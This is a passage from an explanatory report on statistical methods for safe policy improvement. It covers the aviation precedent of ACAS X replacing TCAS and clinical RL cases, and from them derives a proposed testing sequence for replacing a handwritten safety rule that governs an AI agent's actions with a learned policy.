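The first is high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) introduced in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user sets a minimum performance ρ₋, such as the current policy's estimated average. The guarantee is:

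Pr(the method returns a policy with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ

The method has three steps:

1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use importance sampling on the test set to compute a lower confidence bound for the candidate's performance. If the bound is at least ρ₋, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays.

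Each extra candidate tested adds another chance of a false pass, so testing two could raise the error rate to 2δ. In a simulated task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the method using the strictest version of the bound found an improvement from 900 recorded attempts. It returned a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials, compared with the allowed 5%. Versions that make extra statistical assumptions needed as few as 50 attempts.

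The allowed chance of error adds up if a developer keeps updating the policy. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound for k rounds of updates from 2δ to kδ. With monthly updates at δ = 5%, the bound on the chance of at least one bad policy reaches 60% after a year. Keeping the year's total at 5% requires δ of about 0.4% per update. In the rule of three, that would raise the 3 to 5.5, so each test would need almost twice as many cases.

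The second method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It guarantees that the new policy is at most slightly worse than the current one, π_b:

Pr(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the permitted loss. SPIBB follows the current policy where there is little data, rather than accepting or rejecting a whole policy. If an action was recorded fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the current policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times.

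Suppose the current system allows 10% of a certain kind of deletion request, asks a person about 60% and blocks 30%. In a log of 200 such requests, it allowed 20, asked about 120 and blocked 60. If N is 50, the new policy still allows 10%, because 20 records are too few to justify a change. It asks about or blocks the other 90%, depending on which has done better.

Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on 100,000 random datasets and measured both the average result and the worst 1%. On a simulated grid of 25 squares, a rival method did very well on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies from small datasets. One version of their own method, SPIBB, outperformed the current policy even in its worst 1% of results.

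That success was experimental, and the version that did best has no formal guarantee. For the version that has one, the formula gives a ζ of more than 100 on this grid when N is 20. The best possible score is 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. A meaningful guarantee would require millions of records per action. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount of data needed by using known structure in the problem.

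### Newer methods

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas for a single yes-or-no decision. Its method learns a policy that defers to the current one wherever several nearly equally good policies disagree. It then tests the learned policy on held-out data and adopts it only if the lower confidence bound on its gain is above zero. On simulated data with at least 1,000 records, this method found improvements more often than Thomas and colleagues' method and kept the error rate at or below 5%. With 500 records or fewer, a simpler method without deferral did better.

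*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the safe policy allows 2% of requests, the new one would allow 60%, and β is 5, the cap lowers the 60% to 10% and rescaling raises it to 20%. The method uses the safe policy's records to find the largest β that keeps the estimated risk within the user's limit. In a simulated sequence design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals broke the constraints, while the capped policies stayed close to their chosen limits. But the guarantee holds only on average, so a policy could meet it and still fail often in one rare kind of situation.

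SPIBB also inherits the current policy's faults. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it sets no limit on actual danger and assumes the current policy is safe. They add a *shield*, which removes any action whose worst plausible chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. In a maze based on Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. The shield needs lists of the unsafe states and all possible transitions, which are easy to write for a maze but not for an agent with internet access.

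### What would break the guarantees

Hidden confounding can make a statistical guarantee badly wrong. Suppose people approve a deletion only when they know that a backup exists, which is true half the time, and the log doesn't record backups. They approve 5,000 of 10,000 requests, and none does lasting damage. Applying the rule of three to those approvals would suggest, with 95% confidence, that a policy allowing every deletion does lasting damage less than 0.06% of the time. The policy would actually do lasting damage about half the time, because half the requests have no backup.

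*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) handle this by planning for the worst case. Both assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the recorded decisions, then choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the current one. People have to choose the limit because the right one can't be determined from the log. If they choose a cautious limit, there may be no policy with a guaranteed gain, in which case the current policy stays in place.

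The guarantees also no longer hold exactly under distribution shift. Thomas and colleagues assume that future cases follow the same patterns as the recorded ones, and say that their guarantees are only approximate otherwise. Prinster and colleagues write that recalibration may be necessary when the cases change. For AI agents, that could mean recalibrating with every new model.

These methods also need overlap, so none of them can safely loosen a strict rule using only that rule's own log. If the rule always blocks a certain request, SPIBB has no records of allowing it and keeps blocking it, and Prinster and colleagues' cap is β times zero, which is zero.

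## Which tests should come before a learned policy replaces a rule?

Developers should compare a learned policy with the rule on old records, then on live cases without acting on the policy's output, and then in a randomised trial where mistakes would do little harm. They should keep the rule ready for use afterwards. No standard described here requires that whole sequence for AI systems. The closest precedent is in aviation, where regulators have accepted a computed replacement for a handwritten safety rule.

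### How aviation computed a new rule

TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) is the last defence against mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend if one gets too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that its logic is a large set of handwritten if-then rules. The system extends both flight paths in a straight line to estimate when and how closely the aircraft will pass. If the danger is great enough, it picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.

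TCAS has prevented collisions, but it is hard to improve. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) notes that it contains rules "whose justification has been lost", and a small change can affect collision risk in hard-to-predict ways. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a conflicting instruction from a controller. Reversing the advice to the crew following TCAS would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it. TCAS also raises many needless alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal, safe flying.

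ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) replaces the rules with a table of advice. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how engineers compute it:

1. They divide the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, based on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft.
2. They use a model of flight and of pilots' reactions to estimate how likely each piece of advice is to lead to each next state.
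3. They set a large cost for a near collision and small costs for alerting the pilots, reversing the advice or demanding a steeper climb or descent.
4. They work backwards from the moment of a possible collision and find the cheapest advice in every state.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 penalty points for a near collision and 1 for an alert. Two aircraft are at the same height, and the system has two chances left to act. If it waits, there is a 50% chance they will still be at the same height at the next step. A climb at the last chance fails 10% of the time. A climb at the first chance fails 6% of the time, because the other aircraft may drift upwards too.

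| | Cost of waiting | Cost of "climb" |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 |
| One step earlier | 0.5 × 101 = 50.5 | 1 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 61 |

The best advice is to wait at the second-to-last step and climb at the last chance. The calculation for the earlier step uses the 101 from the row above, so engineers have to work backwards. The real table similarly delays its advice when aircraft are at nearly the same height, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

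The whole calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's state once a second and looks up the advice.

### What came before approval

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the new logic with TCAS on four kinds of encounter: radar recordings of more than 100,000 real ones, artificial ones drawn from a statistical model of US airspace, specific procedures with pilot and controller errors added, and rare cases designed to be difficult. ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 47% relative to TCAS and raised 40% fewer alerts overall, but the results varied by type of encounter:

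| Encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because its designers hadn't included them in the model used to compute the table. The overall alert rate would have hidden the worse performance.

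The radar recordings covered only encounters in which TCAS had alerted, so they couldn't be used to find needless alerts that only ACAS X would raise. The designers also tuned the logic over six rounds of testing on the same four sources, so the final scores are less independent than they look.

Later checks partly addressed this. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes how European organisations ran their own validation. They proposed an acceptable threshold for each measure of safety and compatibility with normal operations. They also simulated both the pilot responses assumed in the system's design and realistic ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins proved which advice is safe in an idealised model of two aircraft, and found cases where an early version of the table conflicted with their results.

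The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) intended to put the new logic into existing TCAS equipment for the first flight test, planned for 2013, so that any difference in performance would come from the logic alone. The plan included staged conflicts and normal procedures during which the system should not issue alerts.

EUROCAE then published the performance standard, *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018), in October 2018. ACAS Xa is the version meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft. Eleven months later, EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) corrected problems that had appeared in the first implementations, even after years of simulation. EUROCAE revised the standard again in 2023.

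Acceptance also didn't lead to quick adoption. The FAA's approval standard took effect in February 2020, but *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reports that by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for certification under it, and that European rules didn't yet allow ACAS Xa. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system. ACAS X therefore shows what evidence regulators accepted before use, but not how well a computed policy performs in service.

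The handwritten rules had faced similar tests. MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999) examined about two million simulated encounters for version 7 of TCAS, which made more than 300 changes. Aviation regulators could therefore compare the new logic with a well-measured rule, which most hospitals and AI developers don't have.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

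ACAS X and the AI Clinician were calculated in much the same way. Both used states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards to produce a lookup table, but the probabilities came from different sources. Engineers can calculate where an aircraft would have gone if its pilots had climbed, whereas the AI Clinician's developers had to infer what a different dose would have done from other patients who received that dose, whose doctors had reasons for choosing it.

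ACAS X was computed from a model, not learned from logged decisions. It didn't need records of pilots trying every manoeuvre, so it avoided the confounding and lack of overlap that affect offline RL. It also selects from the same vertical manoeuvres as TCAS, and other aircraft don't learn to evade it.

AI developers have nothing comparable to aviation's models of flight for predicting what an agent will do next or how people will react to it. Replay in a sandbox comes close only for some tasks. A developer who cites aviation to justify replacing a rule after simulation alone would first have to show that the simulation predicts real results as well as those models do.

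### What existing standards cover

Medicine has several standards for studies of AI tools. Most of them govern what researchers must report, not what a tool must achieve:

| Standard | Covers | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies of prediction models | Sources of data, handling of missing values, measures of accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early live studies of decision support | How staff used the tool, errors, changes made during the study |
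| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Version of the algorithm, handling of inputs, analysis of errors |
| US Food and Drug Administration guidance on planned changes (2024) | Updates to AI medical devices | Planned changes, how the maker will test them, their risks |

Researchers could follow any of the first three standards perfectly and report that their tool failed. These standards are still useful, because readers can't judge a trial without knowing which version it tested or whether staff followed the advice.

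Under the guidance on planned changes, a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists future changes to a device, the tests each must pass and their likely effects. If the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. AI developers could use the same idea for a guard model that they retrain for every new agent. But a plan can cover only foreseen changes, and a new agent may have unexpected abilities.

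For policies learned from records, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* proposes a checklist with six steps:

1. Score the policy with fitted Q evaluation (FQE). If the values learned in training are at least twice as high, don't rely on them alone.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the cohort.
3. Estimate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result.
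4. Remove severity from the reward and score the policy again.
5. Look for the same benefit with methods that don't use RL.
6. Check whether the result holds in subgroups.

The last two steps added useful evidence in the stroke study. The author fitted separate outcome models for different treatments, and removing severity eliminated 75% of the apparent benefit in those models too. In the original scores, hospitals whose doctors disagreed most with the policy seemed to have the most to gain, but that pattern disappeared after the adjustment.

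The checklist is a good start, but nobody has validated it outside that study. It doesn't test for the timing errors that grouping records into blocks of time can cause. Because all six steps use past records, a policy that passes them is ready for a live test but not yet for routine care.

AI companies have begun to write their own procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL training run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. The company calls this an aspiration and says matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

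OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release. These reviews assess whether a model and its safeguards together are safe enough. Replacing a rule calls for a narrower test of whether the new safeguard is better than the old one, because a system can pass the general review even if its new safeguard is worse.

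### A proposed sequence

The sequence below is an inference from the clinical cases, the aviation example and these standards. Each step is established practice somewhere, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and the pass criteria are proposals.

| Step | Question | Pass criterion | Clinical case behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the policy and the rule | What exactly would replace what? | Developers have written down both versions, the measures and the largest acceptable increase in harm | NEWS beat one learned score and lost to another |
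| 2. Evaluate offline | Is the estimated gain believable? | The gain survives the checklist and a test with the original timing, and absurd policies score badly | Giving no drugs outscored doctors in most of the AI Clinician's runs |
| 3. Test on later and external data | Does the policy work on cases unlike its training data? | It passes separately for each important site, agent and type of danger | Epic's first sepsis model did far worse at Michigan than its developer had reported |
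| 4. Run silently beside the rule | Does it work on the live feed, and where does it disagree with the rule? | Inputs arrive intact, and reviewers find no unacceptable increase in misses | The infant kidney model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 |
| 5. Randomise at low stakes | Do results improve when the policy acts? | The confidence interval shows a benefit and rules out the unacceptable increase in harm | Copenhagen's accurate alerts didn't significantly improve recognition |
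| 6. Widen in steps | Does the benefit last as the work gets harder? | Each group of users or tasks passes before the next one starts | A sepsis treatment model lost its advantage in complex cases |
| 7. Monitor, with a way back | Is it still working, and can people restore the rule? | Alarms and the switch back have both worked in a rehearsal | COVID-19 caused a jump in sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals |

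Suppose a rule blocks an agent from deleting any branch on a shared code server, and a developer wants a learned policy to decide instead. In step 1, the developer fixes the policy's version, instructions and thresholds, and the agent it will supervise. The developer should also add a better handwritten rule to the comparison. If most of the deletions the policy allows are of branches whose changes are already in the main project, the developer can write that as a rule and may not need the policy. The AI Clinician's developers never compared their policy with an improved handwritten rule.

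In step 2, the developer can replay the blocked deletions on a copy of the server. Where replay is impossible, experts can quickly check the policy for strange advice. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed three intensive care consultants ten old patient records and asked what doses they would give, and how certain they were. On 23% of the occasions compared, a policy of the AI Clinician's type recommended a vasopressor dose outside the range that any of the three would accept. The doses that patients actually received fell outside that range 3% of the time. This was only a small pilot. Unusual advice can also be right, so experts' disagreement is a reason to investigate a policy, not proof that it is bad.

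Step 3 needs records that the developer has never used for tuning, and each further attempt needs a new set. The designers of ACAS X reused their test encounters, which is one reason the separate European validation was valuable.

In step 4, reviewers should check the cases where the rule and the policy disagree, and also a sample of the cases where they agree, since both could miss the same danger. This step can't show how the agent or its user would respond to the policy's decisions.

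That is the purpose of step 5. The developer should include only projects with tested backups and randomise whole projects or teams, because a programmer who worked under both systems could carry habits from one to the other, as may have happened with Copenhagen's dispatchers. The developer should count all harm and lost work in each group, including cases where neither system stepped in.

In step 6, the developer can randomise the order in which teams switch, as the SCREEN trial did with hospital wards, and adjust the results for changes over time.

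Monitoring in step 7 has to detect when the policy has stopped running. In 2006, two aircraft collided over Brazil after one crew failed to notice that their transponder and TCAS were off. Maggard describes how aviation officials later put more emphasis on failures that occur without a warning. The developer should also keep the old rule on a small random share of low-stakes projects, to tell whether a fall in accidents came from the policy or from a more careful agent. Someone also has to maintain the rule, because it may not work as a fallback once the tools change.

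### Should every replacement need a randomised trial?

Some people would require randomised evidence before any learned policy replaces a rule. Clinical experience supports this, because a trial that measures outcomes can catch faults that a test on new records misses. Trials are also easier to run with software than with patients.

But a trial can't measure how often very rare disasters happen. According to Katz and colleagues, jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a new system's rate is no higher, a trial would need almost 2 billion flight hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic. A strict requirement for randomised evidence on collisions would therefore have kept TCAS in place for decades, regardless of the simulation results.

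AI developers have the same difficulty with events such as an agent leaking a whole customer database. They can still use a trial to measure common results, including lost files, interruptions and time spent on repairs. It is reasonable to require such a trial when the policy will make many ordinary decisions, but it can't show that the policy is safe in the worst cases.

### Should the rule stay as a floor?

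A more cautious arrangement keeps the rule in force and lets the learned policy only add interventions. This is a form of *shielding*, in which a fixed check either removes forbidden options before a learned policy chooses or replaces a forbidden choice afterwards. For an AI agent, the possible decisions might be, from least to most strict, "allow", "ask a person", "block" and "stop the session". The software carries out the rule's decision or the policy's, whichever is stricter.

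NICE's sepsis chart has a similar floor, since clinicians can raise the risk level but not lower it. With a floor, every action the rule would block stays blocked, however bad the policy is. That guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's test scores or past data, so the developer needs much less evidence of safety before trying the policy.

The added interventions can also block harmless actions, though. Suppose an agent performs 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The rule misses 5 of the dangerous actions and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. The learned policy alone would miss 3 and block about 400 harmless ones. Used together, they miss between 0 and 3, depending on how many of their misses overlap, so adding the policy stops 2 to 5 more dangerous actions. If the rule would not have blocked any of the harmless actions the policy blocks, adding the policy also blocks about 400 more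 harmless actions, or 80 to 200 for each additional dangerous action stopped.

Those interruptions can reduce safety if programmers stop reading the prompts, or if an agent responds to another block by trying a riskier route. The guarantee therefore covers each decision but not the outcome of a whole session.

In medicine, intervening more often isn't always safer. Patients on wards with visible SCREEN alerts had more *C. difficile* infections, and too much fluid or vasopressor can harm a patient, as can too little. A floor works only when people can rank the possible actions from less to more cautious. It wouldn't have worked for ACAS X, because if TCAS orders a climb and ACAS X orders a descent, neither is more cautious than the other.

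A floor also can't fix a rule that is too strict. ACAS X was valuable partly because it removed needless alerts, and using TCAS as a floor would have kept them all. The developer who wants to allow safe branch deletions has the same problem. In such cases, a narrower floor makes more sense. It would set fixed limits only on the few actions that could do irreversible harm, and the learned policy could relax the other rules once it had passed the tests.

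### Should the evidence depend on the stakes?

Others would ask for more evidence where mistakes are serious or permanent, and less where they are small and easy to undo. Clinical researchers already do this to some extent. The RL policy that chose text messages for people with diabetes didn't need a doctor to check each message, while the insulin policy went through three rounds of expert review before it guided treatment.

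Aviation regulators formally classify each way a system can fail by its severity, and the class determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software. The ACAS Xa standard classifies missing or incorrect advice as "hazardous" and a false alert as "major", which is less severe.

The main weakness is the classification. Maggard reports that some applicants and certification offices wrongly rated the unnoticed loss of TCAS as minor or as having no effect on safety. AI developers have a similar incentive to call an action low-risk, because that lets them release sooner. Stakes can also depend on facts the system doesn't know. Deleting a branch, for example, is reversible only if someone has a copy. Actions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as when an agent reads a password, opens a network connection and sends a file.

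Requiring more evidence when the stakes are higher still fits the clinical and aviation cases better than a uniform requirement, provided that someone other than the developer checks how actions are classified. For reversible actions, silent running followed by a short randomised trial may be enough. For actions that could cause irreversible harm, a fixed limit should stay in place even after the learned policy has passed every test, because no affordable trial would detect a small increase in risk.

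### What if the delay does more harm?

Testing a learned policy leaves the old rule in force, and if the learned policy is better, people suffer harm that it would have prevented. This is a serious objection to long testing, because the old rule may never have passed the tests its replacement faces. About ten years passed between the 2010 report on computed collision logic and the FAA's approval standard. If the simulations were right, TCAS had almost twice the collision risk of its replacement during that time.

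The answer depends on how likely the policy is to be better, and on how quickly people would notice if it weren't. Suppose the rule lets through 50 harmful actions a month. The learned policy would let through 30 if its offline score is right and 110 if the score is badly wrong. The table compares three choices over a year, assuming that a two-month test gives the correct answer:

| Choice | If the policy is better | If the policy is worse |
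|---|---|---|
| Switch now and keep it for the year | 240 fewer harmful actions | 720 more |
| Test for two months, then decide | 200 fewer | No change |
| Switch now, and go back after a month if it is worse | 240 fewer | 60 more |

If a developer can't restore the rule after switching, then switching now beats testing first only if they are at least 95% sure that the learned policy is better. An offline score can rarely justify that much confidence, because standard scoring methods often disagree. With reliable monitoring and a quick way to restore the rule, the required confidence drops to 60%, so a developer who worries about delay has good reason to build both.

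The calculation applies only to harm that people can count and repair. Going back to the rule after a month doesn't undo a database leak, so the case for testing first remains strong for irreparable harm, even when the learned policy is probably better.

People also don't have to be left with the old rule unchanged during testing. Silent running can start while offline evaluation continues, and half the projects in a randomised trial get the new policy immediately. Developers can also repair the rule in the meantime, as engineers did when they changed TCAS after the Überlingen collision to handle a crew that doesn't follow its advice. If the repaired rule catches most of what the learned policy would have caught, the delay does little harm.
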